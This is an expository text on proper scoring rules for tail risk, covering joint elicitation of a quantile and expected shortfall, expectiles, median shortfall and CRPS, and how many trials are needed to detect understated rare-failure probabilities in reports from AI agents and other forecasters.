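The reserve also explains why the ES is 14 when each system on its own has an ES of 10. If the engineer knew the job would go to A, the best reserve would be 10, at a cost of 10. For B, the best reserve would be zero, with an expected cost of 10. The unsure forecaster has to choose one reserve for both, and a reserve of 10 costs 10 under A and 18 under B, which averages 14. The ES is 4 higher because the forecaster doesn't know where the tail starts.

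### From the cost to a score

The auditor can't observe H(v), because it is an average over everything that might have happened. But once the loss is known, the auditor can calculate

Z = v + (L − v)+/(1 − α),

and the expected value of Z is H(v). Squared error between the reported ES, e, and Z fails for the same reason as the score with a self-chosen threshold: a reporter can name a quantile that no loss can exceed, give the same number for e and pay nothing.

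The joint score is

S(v, e; L) = [v + (L − v)+/(1 − α)]/e + log e − 1,

where log is the natural logarithm. Its expected value is H(v)/e + log e − 1. The derivative with respect to e is (e − H(v))/e², so for any reported quantile the best e is H(v), and the expected penalty is then log H(v). Because the logarithm is an increasing function, the reporter now wants the v that makes H(v) as small as possible. That is the true quantile, where H(v) equals ES. The best report is therefore the true pair, with an expected penalty of log ES.

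For the forecaster who is unsure between A and B, some possible reports compare as follows:

| Reported quantile | Reported ES | Expected penalty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 14 | 2.639 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.703 |
| 10 | 20 | 2.696 |
| 20 | 23 | 3.135 |
| 0 | 10 | 6.803 |

The first row gives the true values. The correct pair is (10, 10) for A alone and (0, 10) for B alone. Because these pairs differ, Osband's condition no longer requires the mixture to have the same expected shortfall as A and B.

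The understated pair (10, 10) does slightly better than the honest pair in 99 runs out of 100 and much worse in the other one, which the averages don't show. When the job loses 0 or 10, the penalty is 2.30 for the understated pair and 2.35 for the honest pair. When it loses 50, the penalties are 42.3 and 30.9.

The joint score also closes the loopholes in the failed repairs. In the engineer's table, with α = 0.99, the honest pair ($500, $100,250) has an expected penalty of 11.5. Reporting $200,000 for both numbers raises the penalty to 12.2, and a trillion dollars for both raises it to 27.6. For the exponential losses, the exaggerated pair (5.30, 6.30), which beat the true pair under the last repair, has the higher expected penalty under the joint score, 1.761 against 1.724.

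If the reported quantile is correct, the extra penalty for a wrong e is r − 1 − log r, where r is the true ES divided by the reported ES. Reporting half the true ES adds 0.307 and reporting double adds 0.193, so the score penalizes understatement more than overstatement by the same factor.

### What a wrong quantile does to the other number

H(v) is never below ES. A reporter that has to report a wrong quantile, whether too high or too low, therefore gets its best score by reporting an ES that is too high. In the A/B example, the best ES to report is 23 with a quantile of 20, and 34.5 with a quantile of 5. With a quantile of 20, reporting the true ES of 14 gives an expected penalty of 3.282, compared with 3.135 for reporting 23.

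The reporter still has no reason to choose a wrong quantile. Fissler, Liu and colleagues (2024) prove in *Elicitability and identifiability of tail risk measures* that the lowest penalty a reporter can reach rises as the quantile moves further from the truth in either direction. But someone else might set the quantile wrongly. If the engineer's company fixes v at a round dollar limit of $10,000, for instance, the best ES to report is $105,000 instead of $100,250. The error is small here because H is fairly flat between $500 and $200,000. A wrong quantile can't lower the best ES to report, so an auditor who finds an ES that is too low should look for mistaken beliefs about the losses or a reward outside the score.

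When the probability of harm is less than the tail share, 1 − α, as with Acerbi and Tasche's bond, the quantile is zero and ES is H(0), the mean loss divided by the tail share. The only difficulty in reporting ES is then estimating the mean loss.

### The family of joint scores

The logarithm is one choice among many. Fissler and Ziegel (2015), in *Higher order elicitability and Osband's principle*, which a journal published the following year, gave the first fully general proof that the quantile and ES are jointly elicitable, and described the scores that work. With losses positive, as in the version that Nolde and Ziegel (2016), in *Elicitability and backtesting*, use, and after dividing by 1 − α, the scores have the form

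S(v, e; L) = K(e) + K′(e) × (Z − e) + g(v) + (g(L) − g(v))+/(1 − α).

Here Z is the same as before, K is a strictly increasing and strictly concave function, and g is an increasing function, possibly constant. Choosing K(e) = log e and g = 0 gives the joint score above. Adding a term that depends only on the loss doesn't change the reporter's incentives, because the reporter can't influence that term.

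The tangent-line argument for means also explains the conditions on K. On average, the first two terms equal the height at H(v) of the tangent to K at e. Because K is strictly concave, that height is lowest at e = H(v), where it equals K(H(v)). If K is also increasing, the reporter does best by choosing v to make H(v) as small as possible. If K is concave but decreasing, the best v makes H(v) as large as possible. For example, K(e) = −e², which amounts to squared error without its Z² term, is decreasing for positive e, so the best report is an absurdly large quantile.

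The terms in g are an ordinary quantile score. They are optional, but with a steep enough g the score can work even when K decreases. Acerbi and Székely proposed a score of this kind before the general result. It works only for distributions whose ES is less than W times the quantile, where the auditor picks W in advance. Nolde and Ziegel object that in practice nobody can say which W would cover every case. This problem is worse for losses from AI tasks. W would have to exceed 200 for the engineer's table, and no W is large enough for system B, because its quantile is zero.

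Fissler and Ziegel show that, under some further regularity conditions, every strictly consistent score for the pair belongs to this family. No score in the family is the sum of a penalty for the quantile and a separate penalty for ES. Osband's thesis had claimed that any score for a group of quantities that includes a quantile must split in this way, and Fissler and Ziegel point out that their result contradicts this claim.

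The scores also require the loss distribution to have a finite mean, since otherwise ES may be infinite, and a unique α-quantile. The quantile is not unique when the probability of staying at or below some loss is exactly α and there is a gap before the next possible loss. This happens in the engineer's table at α = 0.995, where the expected cost H is the same for every reserve from $500 to $200,000. Any value in that range is then an equally good quantile report, though the best ES report is still a single value, $200,000. Fissler and colleagues remove the uniqueness requirement by counting every number in the range as a correct quantile.

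The 2015 theorem needed a correction because its general version lets the auditor restrict which pairs a reporter may submit, and its conditions were too weak for some restrictions. Fissler and Ziegel (2019), in *Supplement to "Erratum"*, give a counterexample at α = 0.95 in which the auditor accepts only quantiles at or below zero, with an ES no larger in absolute value than the quantile. For a task that is certain to lose nothing, the truthful pair (0, 0) gets a penalty of −2, while a quantile of −2 with an ES of 1.8 gets a lower penalty of about −11.6. The corrected theorem adds a condition on the set of permitted pairs. The usual choices meet it, including all pairs in which ES is at least as large as the quantile, and all pairs in which ES is positive. The logarithmic joint score needs only the restriction to positive ES.

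### Converting the finance version

In finance, the logarithmic member goes by the name FZ0. Patton, Ziegel and Chen (2017), in *Dynamic Semiparametric Models for Expected Shortfall (and Value-at-Risk)*, write it for a return Y, where bad outcomes are negative and α is a small number such as 0.05:

FZ0 = −1{Y ≤ v}(v − Y)/(αe) + v/e + log(−e) − 1.

The symbol 1{Y ≤ v} equals 1 if the return is at or below v and 0 otherwise. Replacing Y with −L, v with −v, e with −e and α with 1 − α gives the joint score above. For a standard normal return and a 5% tail, the correct pair is (−1.64, −2.06) before this conversion and (1.64, 2.06) after it, where α = 0.95.

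Forgetting to convert the signs of the reports quickly produces a visible error, because the formula then takes the logarithm of a negative number. Forgetting to convert α is more dangerous because the code still runs normally. If someone changes all the signs but enters 0.99 where the finance formula uses 0.01, the score rewards the reporter for giving the average of the worst 99% of outcomes, which is close to the ordinary mean.

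FZ0 also requires a positive ES. This is rarely a problem for a bank, but an AI system may believe that a harmless task can't cause any loss. Its quantile and ES are then both zero, and the score has no best report, because log e keeps falling as e approaches zero. Very small positive ES reports are allowed but risky. At α = 0.99, a reporter who gives a quantile of zero and an ES of $1 gets a penalty of −1 if nothing goes wrong and about 50,000 if the task loses $500. A zero quantile is fine as long as ES is positive, as it is for system B.

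An auditor could require a minimum ES, or could use K(e) = log(1 + e), which meets the same conditions and stays finite at zero. But the 1 in this formula has the same unit as e, so switching from dollars to thousands of dollars changes the scoring rule and could change which forecaster it favors.

### Why the choice within the family matters

The true pair has the lowest expected penalty under every member of the family, but different members can rank two wrong reports differently, as the Brier and log scores can. Nolde and Ziegel also use the member with K(e) = √e, whose expected penalty is (H(v) + e)/(2√e). In the A/B example, this penalty is 3.742 for the true pair (10, 14), 3.795 for (10, 10) and 3.801 for (10, 20), so the forecaster who reports (10, 10) beats the one who reports (10, 20). The logarithmic score reverses that order, with penalties of 2.703 for (10, 10) and 2.696 for (10,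 20).

Both scores are valid, but they rank the two errors differently. A report of 10 misses by fewer dollars but does slightly worse under the logarithmic score, which depends on ratios and penalizes understatement more than overstatement.

Such disagreements are normal. One forecast dominates another if it has the lower expected penalty under every consistent score for the quantity. Nolde and Ziegel report that other researchers who looked for dominance in real forecasting data almost never found it. An auditor who plans to rank imperfect systems therefore has to choose a score, and should announce it before the reports come in so that the auditor can't choose one that favors a particular system.

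The main argument for the logarithmic member is that changing the unit of loss doesn't change the gaps between forecasters' penalties. Multiplying all losses and reports by the same number just adds a constant to every penalty. Patton and colleagues prove that, when the quantile and ES are both positive, this is the only member that keeps the gaps unchanged, apart from rescaling and added constants. If the quantile can have either sign, one free parameter remains, and they note that its value may affect how misspecified models rank. Nolde and Ziegel add that, in earlier work on forecasting volatility, scores of this type had the best overall power to tell forecasters apart.

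Changing the unit also leaves rankings under the square-root score unchanged, because it multiplies every gap between scores by the same factor. The two scores differ when an auditor averages over tasks of very different sizes. Suppose two tasks have the same pattern of risks, but the possible losses are hundreds of dollars on one and 10,000 times as large on the other. The penalty for understating ES by 30% is the same on both tasks under the logarithmic score, but 100 times as large on the larger task under the square-root score.

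The better treatment depends on the purpose. A company might prefer the logarithm if it wants to know which agent estimates its own risks well, because a few big deployments are then less likely to determine the ranking. But if the company has to pay for the losses, it has good reason to give the big deployments more weight.

### How many numbers a quantity needs

Like ES, the variance can't be scored alone, but it can be scored together with the mean. This works because the mean and variance carry the same information as the mean of L and the mean of L², each of which is elicitable separately. Frongillo and Kash conjectured in 2015 that all pairs of this kind can be converted into separately elicitable quantities. Fissler and Ziegel refuted the conjecture, using the quantile and ES as a counterexample.

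Frongillo and Kash (2015) then built a more general theory in *Elicitation Complexity of Statistical Properties*. They say that a close look at the score for ES inspired one of its main theorems. They ask how many numbers a reporter must give, rather than whether a quantity is elicitable. The elicitation complexity of a quantity is the smallest number of jointly elicitable numbers from which someone can calculate it.

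Without a restriction, the definition would give every quantity a complexity of one, because a single real number has enough digits to encode an entire probability distribution. Frongillo and Kash mostly require the reported numbers to be identifiable, meaning that the correct values are exactly those that make certain averages equal zero. For the quantile of a continuous loss, the average is P(L > v) − (1 − α).

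With this restriction, ES has a complexity of two. Two numbers are enough because the reserve formula expresses ES as the lowest expected value of a penalty. Frongillo and Kash prove that any such quantity can be scored jointly with the report that achieves the lowest value. The variance is another example, since it is the lowest expected squared error and the mean achieves it. Using the logarithm again gives (L − m)²/s + log s − 1 as a score for a reported mean m and variance s. Apart from constants, this is twice the log score of a normal distribution. Similarly, one of the joint scores for ES is the log score of an asymmetric Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak and exponential tails of different widths. Patton and colleagues credit James Taylor with this finding.

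One number is not enough to determine ES, by an argument similar to the A/B example. Suppose a single elicitable number determined ES, and two distributions shared that number but had different quantiles. They would have the same ES. Their mixture would have it too, because elicitable reports pass Osband's test and the mixture would therefore share the number. But no single reserve is best for both distributions, so the mixture's ES must be higher than theirs, which is a contradiction. Any elicitable report that determines ES must therefore determine the quantile as well. The quantile alone doesn't determine ES, so under the identifiability restriction the reporter needs a second number.

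Some other quantities require more reported numbers than ES. A weighted average of ES at 0.9 and ES at 0.99 has a complexity of three, and its joint score uses both quantiles and the weighted average. Each further tail level in the average adds one to the complexity. Shannon entropy, a measure of how uncertain a distribution is, requires n − 1 numbers when there are n possible outcomes and infinitely many for a general continuous loss. By comparison, an auditor who wants ES has to ask for only one extra number, the quantile, which is informative in its own right.

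### Other summaries of the tail

ES is the mean of the tail, and the mean has many scores. Fissler and colleagues ask whether other summaries of the tail inherit a score in the same way. Suppose S*(x, L) is a strictly consistent score for some quantity, such as the mean or an expectile. Their score for a reported quantile v and a reported tail summary x, after dividing by 1 − α, is

S*(x, v) + (S*(x, L) − S*(x, v))+/(1 − α).

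This is the reserve formula again, with the penalty S* in place of the loss. Choosing the best v gives the average of S* over the 1 − α share of outcomes where S* is highest, and choosing the best x then gives the desired summary of the tail. This works only if the outcomes with the highest penalties are also those with the highest losses, so the theorem requires S*(x, L) to increase with L for every permitted x.

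Squared error violates this requirement because a loss far below x gets a higher penalty than a loss equal to x. An auditor can sometimes repair such a score by adding a term that depends only on the loss. If reports of ES cannot exceed a maximum M, adding 2ML to the squared error makes it increase with the loss, and the formula then gives a valid joint score for the quantile and ES. Without a maximum, no added term is large enough for every possible report.

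The method covers the tail expectile, which applies the asymmetric squared error of an ordinary expectile to the worst 1 − α share of outcomes. The paper introduces a joint score for the tail expectile and the quantile. When the upper side gets more weight, the tail expectile is higher than ES and responds more strongly to the most extreme losses. The method also covers ratios of averages in the tail, under mild smoothness conditions.

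Scoring a risk measure together with a quantile doesn't work for every measure that involves a tail. CoVaR, which economists use to study how trouble spreads between banks, is a quantile of one loss given that another loss is in its tail. Fissler and colleagues cite earlier work showing that CoVaR and the other loss's quantile are generally not jointly elicitable, even though the pair passes Osband's test. The method fails because each observation consists of two losses instead of one. An auditor who wants to know how badly one AI system performs when another is performing at its worst would face the same obstacle.

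## Choosing which tail quantity to ask for

A joint score can reward an honest ES report, but ES may not be worth asking for when harm is rare. If the probability of harm is smaller than the tail probability, ES is just the mean loss multiplied by a constant. An auditor then learns more from other quantities, most of which are easier to score.

### When harm is rarer than the tail

Suppose the chance of any loss is at most 1 − α under every belief the reporter might hold. L is then zero with probability at least α, so the quantile is zero. With a reserve of zero, the reserve formula gives

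ES = E[L]/(1 − α).

An auditor can score a rescaled mean on its own. Gneiting gives the rule, which goes back to Osband: convert the report back to the original quantity, then apply any score that works for that quantity. With squared error, the penalty for reporting e is

((1 − α)e − L)²,

and its expected value is lowest at the true ES. The logarithmic joint score also turns into a score for the mean. With the quantile at zero, it is L/((1 − α)e) + log e − 1. Apart from terms that the reporter can't influence, this is the score for the mean with φ(x) = −log x.

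The impossibility result doesn't apply here because all these beliefs share a quantile of zero.

Consider a failure that happens once in 10,000 tasks and costs $2 million. The mean loss is $200 per task. ES is $20,000 at the 99% level, $200,000 at 99.9% and $2 million at 99.99%. The figures at 99% and 99.9% add nothing to the mean, as a comparison with two other failures shows:

| Failure | Mean loss | ES at 99% | ES at 99.9% | ES at 99.99% |
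| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 1,000, costing $200,000 | $200 | $20,000 | $200,000 | $200,000 |
| 1 in 10,000, costing $2 million | $200 | $20,000 | $200,000 | $2 million |
| 1 in 100,000, costing $20 million | $200 | $20,000 | $200,000 | $2 million |

The costs of the three failures differ by up to a factor of 100, but ES is the same for all three at 99% and at 99.9%. At 99.99%, ES separates the $200,000 failure from the other two, because that failure's probability is greater than the 0.01% tail share. It doesn't separate the $2 million failure from the $20 million one.

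The shortcut works only if harm is rare under every belief the reporter might hold. At α = 0.99, a system that loses 10 in 2% of cases has an ES of 10, and so does one that loses 20 in 0.5% of cases. For a reporter who thinks the two are equally likely, the ES is 12.5. So once a harm rate of 2% is possible, no score works for ES alone. If the auditor uses the rescaled squared error anyway, the best report is E[L]/(1 − α), which is never below ES. It is $113,750 instead of $100,250 for the engineer's table, and 100 times the true ES for a loss that is certain to happen.

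Whether harm is rare also depends on what the auditor counts as a loss and over what period. In the engineer's table, 28% of patches fail, so harm is common if a failed patch counts and rare if only a deleted database does. If a company runs 10,000 tasks a month, each with an independent 1-in-10,000 chance of the $2 million failure, the chance of at least one such failure in a month is 63%. The ES of the monthly loss at 99% is about $8.9 million, which the auditor couldn't work out from the mean of $2 million alone. For monthly losses like these, it makes sense to ask for the quantile and ES together.

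### Fixing a threshold instead of a share

An auditor can fix a severity u, such as $10,000, and ask how often losses exceed it and how large those losses are. This way, the auditor doesn't depend on where the reporter thinks the tail starts.

The simplest quantity to ask for is the probability of failure, which the Brier and log scores can evaluate. It helps the engineer decide whether to delegate a task, but it doesn't reflect severity, because a failed patch and a deleted database each count as one failure.

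The same scores work for the probability that the loss exceeds u. A decision maker can learn from this probability how often a loss would exceed an important limit, such as the maximum an insurer will pay, but not by how much.

The mean loss given L > u measures that missing severity. The auditor can score it with squared error on the runs above u, because the auditor, not the reporter, chose u. In the engineer's table, this mean is $200,000. It does not show how often such losses happen, but multiplying it by the exceedance probability of 0.005 gives $1,000, the part of the $1,137.50 mean loss that comes from severe events.

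An auditor who wants both numbers can simply add the two penalties, which doesn't work for a quantile and ES. *Locally tail-scale invariant scoring rules for evaluation of extreme value forecasts* (2023) describes a version for reporters who give a probability density f for the losses above u. One part is the log score for whether the loss exceeds u. The other is the log score for the size of the loss, given that it does. If F(u) is the reported probability of staying at or below u, the total penalty for a loss above u is

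−log(1 − F(u)) − log[f(L)/(1 − F(u))] = −log f(L),

and the penalty for any other loss is −log F(u). The combined score is proper.

The score for the exceedance probability must include runs without a severe loss. If the auditor applies the Brier score only after losses above u, the penalty is always (q − 1)², and the agent scores best by reporting that such a loss is certain. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (2015) names this problem and observes that public evaluation of forecasts often happens only after an extreme event. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) warns that evaluators who look only at extreme events may also wrongly conclude that a calibrated forecast has little value. A company that reviews an agent's risk reports only after incidents would therefore reward exaggeration and undervalue honest reports. An agent that gave a deletion a 0.5% chance would look careless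 whenever the deletion happened, even if 0.5% was right.

Fixed thresholds and fixed tail levels also respond differently when a system becomes more dangerous. Suppose the chance of deleting the database rises from 0.5% to 1% and then to 5%, while the chance of a successful patch falls by the same amount. The probability of losing more than $10,000 rises as much as the chance of deletion does. ES at 99% rises from $100,250 to $200,000 and then stays there, because deletions already fill the worst 1% of outcomes, so an auditor who watched only ES would miss the increase from 1% to 5%.

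A threshold in dollars suits only tasks of a certain size. The chance of losing more than $10,000 is zero for a task whose worst outcome costs $3,000, and it equals the probability of failure for a task where every failure costs at least $50,000. A tail level adjusts to the size of the task, which helps when nobody knows in advance how large the harm could be.

### Median shortfall

Kou and Peng (2014), in *On the Measurement of Economic Tail Risk*, propose replacing the mean of the tail with its median, which they call median shortfall. For any loss x at or above the α-quantile, the fraction of the worst 1 − α share of outcomes that is at or below x is (F(x) − α)/(1 − α). This fraction reaches one half when F(x) = (1 + α)/2. Median shortfall at 99% is therefore the 99.5% quantile, and we can score it with the lopsided absolute error for that quantile.

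Kou and Peng start from axioms based on an economic theory of choice under uncertainty. They prove that the only elicitable risk measures satisfying these axioms are the quantiles and the mean. Ziegel showed that requiring coherence instead leads to expectiles. ES satisfies both sets of requirements but isn't elicitable, so the auditor choosing a substitute has to decide which of its other properties to give up.

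The main argument for median shortfall is that it depends less than ES on the choice of model. Kou and Peng fitted two models to daily returns of the S&P 500 share index, one with normally distributed shocks and one with fatter-tailed shocks. For a $1 million portfolio, switching to the fatter tails raised the one-day ES at 99% from $23,546 to $27,863. Median shortfall rose less, from $22,738 to $25,807.

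Median shortfall is more stable partly because it ignores how bad the worst outcomes are. Kou and Peng defend this with the example of a pedestrian with a tiny chance of being killed by a car. If that loss is infinite, so is ES, which implies that the pedestrian should never go out. Median shortfall remains finite. But the same insensitivity makes median shortfall a poor choice for catastrophic AI failures, since any harm rarer than half the tail share has no effect on it. For the 1-in-10,000 failure, median shortfall is zero at both 99% and 99.9%, whether the failure costs $2 million or $2 billion.

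*What is the best risk measure in practice* also questions whether sensitivity to large losses is a fault. It argues that large values are part of the process in finance and insurance, and that insurers may record large claims more accurately than small ones. It also points out that ES is robust under a different definition, based on the Wasserstein distance, which accounts for how far a change moves the losses. Moving a tiny probability from $500 to $20 million then counts as a large change, as it should for someone who has to pay the loss.

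Like any quantile, median shortfall can jump when a probability changes slightly. In the engineer's table, raising the chance of deletion from 0.5% to 0.51% moves the 99% median shortfall from $500 to $200,000.

Asking for several quantiles reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. *What is the best risk measure in practice* suggests replacing ES with four quantiles for backtesting. In the engineer's table, the quantiles at 0.99, 0.9925 and 0.995 are all $500, and the quantile at 0.9975 is $200,000. The average of the four is $50,375, about half the true ES.

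### Expectiles

The expectile at level τ is the number x that satisfies

τ E[(L − x)+] = (1 − τ) E[(x − L)+].

If x is a reserve against a loss L, E[(L − x)+] is the average overrun and E[(x − L)+] is the average amount left unused. At the 99% expectile (τ = 0.99), the average unused amount is 99 times the average overrun. The score for an expectile report is squared error, weighted by τ when the loss is above the report and by 1 − τ when it is below. In the engineer's table, the 99% expectile is about $66,500.

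Unlike a quantile, an expectile responds to the size of every loss, however rare. If the database cost $20 million instead of $200,000, the expectile would rise to about $6.6 million. But an expectile is hard to explain to a decision maker, because it is neither the cost of a bad outcome nor the chance of one.

Expectiles have the same problem with rare harms. For the 1-in-10,000 failure, the 99% expectile is about $19,600, compared with an ES of $20,000. When harm is much rarer than 1 − τ, the expectile is close to the mean times τ/(1 − τ), so it too provides almost no information beyond the mean. *Estimation risk in conditional expectiles* (2026) states that expectiles above the 50% level are always below both the quantile and ES at the same level. This is not true of the quantile here, because the quantile is zero.

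Expectiles have another drawback: they can make running several systems look like it spreads the risk even when the systems fail for a shared reason. Suppose one underlying fault makes deployment X lose 100 in the worst 1% of cases and deployment Y lose 100 in the worst 10%, and X never fails unless Y does. At τ = 0.9, the separate expectiles are 8.3 and 50, but the expectile of the combined loss is 55, less than their sum of 58.3, though neither deployment protects against the other's failures. ES at the same level is 10 and 100 separately and 110 together, so it shows no such reduction. *What is the best risk measure in practice* gives this as a reason for caution about expectiles and concludes that the evidence doesn't justify replacing ES with them in every application.

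### A full distribution

An auditor who doesn't want to choose one quantity can ask for the whole loss distribution. The continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS, compares the reported probability F(z) of a loss no greater than z with what happened, for every z:

CRPS = ∫ (F(z) − 1{L ≤ z})² dz.

At each z, the expression inside the integral is the Brier penalty for predicting whether the loss will exceed z. As *Forecast verification for extreme value distributions* (2012) notes, the CRPS therefore adds up the Brier scores for all possible thresholds. It is strictly proper for distributions with a finite mean, a condition that *Learning calibrated probabilistic forecasts using Koopman mode decomposition* (2026) states. Unlike the log score, it remains finite when a finite loss occurs that the reporter thought impossible.

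As well as ES, the auditor can calculate a narrower quantity from the reported distribution and score that. Gneiting shows that any consistent score for a quantity becomes a proper scoring rule when the auditor applies it to the value implied by the reported distribution.

Simplifying the description of a distribution can remove its tail. *Forecasting Daily Household Electricity Demand in a Hot-Arid City* (2026) approximates the CRPS from nine quantiles, at levels from 0.1 to 0.9. The paper notes that this leaves out the outer tails, which does little harm for ordinary electricity use. But in the engineer's table, seven of those quantiles are $0 and two are $500. A reporter who thought the agent could never delete a database could give the same nine numbers.

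To concentrate on severe losses, the auditor can calculate the CRPS integral only for z above u. This is the same as replacing every loss below u with u, in both the forecast and the outcome, before calculating the ordinary CRPS. This threshold-weighted CRPS covers both the probability and the size of losses above u. It still penalizes a false alarm when the loss stays below u, so it doesn't reward constant predictions of disaster.

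This choice can change which forecaster scores better, because a forecaster can be worse overall but better in the tail. Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the record*, compared four AI systems with IFS-ENS, a leading physics-based system, on record-breaking weather over land in 2022. For wind speeds two days ahead, the AI system ArchesWeatherGen had a 19.5% worse ordinary CRPS than IFS-ENS but an 18.9% better score above the previous record.

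The same study contains a real case of the forecaster's dilemma. For heat far beyond previous records, the AI system WeatherNext 2 had a threshold-weighted score 60.9% better than that of IFS-ENS two days ahead. But when Van Velthoven and colleagues scored only the 28 cases where such heat occurred, WeatherNext 2's CRPS was 17.9% worse. IFS-ENS had forecast these events about eight times as often as they happened, which helps a forecaster when only the cases where the event occurred are scored. The size of the difference is uncertain because there were so few cases, and many may have come from the same heatwaves.

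Brehmer and Strokorb showed that some features of the extreme tail, such as how quickly probability falls as losses grow, cannot be checked even when a system reports a full distribution.

### Matching the quantity to the decision

For most AI harms, the exceedance probability and the mean loss above a fixed threshold are the best starting point. They separate how often severe harm happens from how bad it is, and an auditor can score both without knowing where the reporter thinks the tail begins. The other quantities suit narrower purposes:

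| Quantity | Score | Suitable use for AI harms |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mean loss | Squared error | Budgeting for the average cost of many similar tasks; replaces ES when harm is rarer than 1 − α |
| Failure probability | Brier or log score | Deciding whether to delegate a task or have someone check the result |
| Probability of a loss above fixed u | Brier or log score, on every run | Tracking defined severe events, such as data deletion or losses above an insurance limit |
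| Mean loss given L > u | Squared error, only on runs with L > u | Estimating the cost of a severe incident, alongside its probability |
| Quantile, including median shortfall | Lopsided absolute error | Setting a limit that losses should rarely exceed, if rarer catastrophes have separate reports |
| Quantile and ES together | Joint score | Total losses over a month or many deployments, where harm is more common than 1 − α |
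| Expectile | Lopsided squared error | Ranking systems on a single number that responds to severe losses |
| Full distribution | CRPS, or threshold-weighted CRPS for severe losses | High-stakes deployments where several people need different figures |

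## How weakly scores register errors about rare events

Under a strictly proper score, the truthful report has the lowest expected penalty, but the expected penalty for a false report may be only slightly higher. When failures are rare, the difference is so small that random variation can obscure it for thousands of trials.

### A tenfold understatement

Suppose an agent fails with probability 0.001 and reports 0.0001. Its expected Brier penalty is higher than an honest reporter's by 0.0009², or about 0.0000008. Under the log score, the excess is about 0.0014.

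Whether an auditor would notice depends on how much the penalties vary between trials. The formulas appear in a paper on judging earthquake forecasts by Serafini, Naylor and colleagues (2021), *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules*. Take the false report's penalty minus the honest report's, and call this difference d₀ on a trial without a failure and d₁ on a trial with one. If p is the true failure probability, the difference has

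mean = d₀ + p(d₁ − d₀)
variance = p(1 − p)(d₁ − d₀)².

Averaging over n trials divides the variance by n, so the expected gap reaches two standard errors when n = 4 × variance / mean². For the Brier score, d₀ is −0.00000099 and d₁ is 0.0018, which gives about 19,700 trials. For the log score, d₀ is −0.0009 and d₁ is 2.3, which gives about 10,800. The false report scores slightly better on every trial without a failure, so the evidence against it comes entirely from the failures, about 20 for the Brier score and 11 for the log score.

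The same calculation for other tenfold understatements gives:

| True probability | Report | Excess Brier penalty | Excess log penalty | Trials needed, Brier | Trials needed, log |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.0081 | 0.14 | 180 | 100 |
| 0.001 | 0.0001 | 0.00000081 | 0.0014 | 19,700 | 10,800 |
| 0.000001 | 0.0000001 | 0.00000000000081 | 0.0000014 | 19.8 million | 10.8 million |

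The number of failures needed barely changes as the risk gets rarer, so halving the risk roughly doubles the number of trials needed. Common events need far fewer trials. MacKay (2025), in *Who has the best probabilities?*, calculates that if an event has a probability of one half, 400 questions are enough to separate an accurate forecaster from one who is off by ten percentage points by two standard errors.

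These figures are also somewhat optimistic. If the expected gap is two standard errors, the observed gap will be smaller than that about half the time. An auditor who wants an 80% chance of seeing a gap of at least two standard errors needs roughly twice as many trials.

The log score needs fewer trials here because it has a lower threshold for favoring the higher report, not because it extracts more information from the trials. Serafini and colleagues show that if every trial has the same failure probability and each forecaster always gives the same number, the score difference depends on the data only through the count of failures. The report of 0.001 beats 0.0001 under Brier when there are more than 5.5 failures per 10,000 trials, and under the log score when there are more than 3.9. The lower threshold helps when the higher report is true. If 0.0001 were true instead, the formula would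 give about 2,000 trials for Brier and 4,700 for the log score, although it is only a rough guide with so few failures.

An auditor should therefore be prepared to announce no winner. Serafini and colleagues compare two forecasts of the probability of an earthquake in each of 10,000 grid cells, one of 0.001 and the other a third of that, using a confidence interval for the score difference. The interval favors the higher forecast only if more than 12 cells have an earthquake, and the lower one only if fewer than two do. If 0.001 is correct, the expected number is 10 and the chance of more than 12 is about one in five, so 10,000 observations usually wouldn't show which forecast is better. Only more failures, or outcomes that carry more information than a yes or no, would help.

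### Rare questions in a mixed average

The Brier score has another problem when an auditor averages rare and ordinary questions together. Reporting 0.0001 for an event whose true probability is 0.001 raises the expected penalty no more than giving a fair coin a 49.91% chance of heads. Under the log score, it raises the penalty as much as giving the coin a 47.4% chance, which is a small but not negligible error.

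*Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) shows how the small penalties on rare events can affect a ranking. In its example, a benchmark has 50 questions with a 50% base rate and 50 rare-event questions with a 5% base rate. A forecaster who knows only the base rates has an average Brier penalty of 0.25 on the first group and 0.0475 on the second. One competitor predicts every rare event perfectly but knows only the base rate for the first group, so its overall average is 0.125. Another knows only the base rate for the rare events but reduces its penalty on the first group to 0.15. Its overall average is about 0.1, so it ranks higher.

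The log score narrows the gap but doesn't reverse the ranking. If the second competitor gets its 0.15 from calibrated reports of 82% and 18%, its log penalty is 0.338, compared with 0.347 for the competitor with perfect foresight of rare events. For risks of 1 in 1,000, perfect predictions on half the questions would lower the average Brier score by only 0.0005.

Paleka and colleagues recommend reporting at least the Brier score, the log score and calibration. For tail risks, I think questions about rare events also need their own average, because errors on them can have little effect on the overall average, even with the log score.

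An auditor who needs a single number can give rare questions more weight, as long as the weights don't depend on the reports or the outcomes. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, do something similar when they compare methods for estimating how often small language models produce particular tokens. The true probabilities are between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion, and earlier researchers had measured them by running the models on about 4.3 billion random inputs. The weights depend only on these true probabilities and make the same percentage error count about equally at every level of rarity. The best estimate for each token is still its true probability.

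Nobody has such a reference for a deployed agent's rare failures, but an auditor could set a weight for each type of question in advance. This would stop ordinary questions from dominating the average. It wouldn't reduce the number of trials needed to judge answers about rare failures, because a weight multiplies the noise as much as the signal.

### Scoring only the disasters

Another way to give rare events more weight is to score only the cases where they happened, but this rewards predictions of disaster, a problem known as the forecaster's dilemma.

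*Forecaster's Dilemma* recounts that prosecutors put a group of seismologists on trial for not warning the public before the 2009 earthquake in L'Aquila, Italy, which killed 309 people. A court convicted six scientists and an official of involuntary manslaughter in 2012, and the Supreme Court acquitted the scientists in 2015. Serafini and colleagues chose 0.001 for their example because it is comparable to the estimated probability of an earthquake above magnitude 5.5 in that area in the days before the disaster, and one earthquake can't show that such an estimate was wrong.

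The same distortion occurs in a milder form if an auditor counts failures more heavily than successes. Suppose the auditor multiplies the Brier or log penalty by w after a failure and leaves it unchanged otherwise. The best report is then

wp / (wp + 1 − p)

instead of p. With w = 100, an agent that believes its failure probability is 0.1% does best by reporting 9.1%. As w grows, the best report approaches 100%, which is the result of scoring failures alone.

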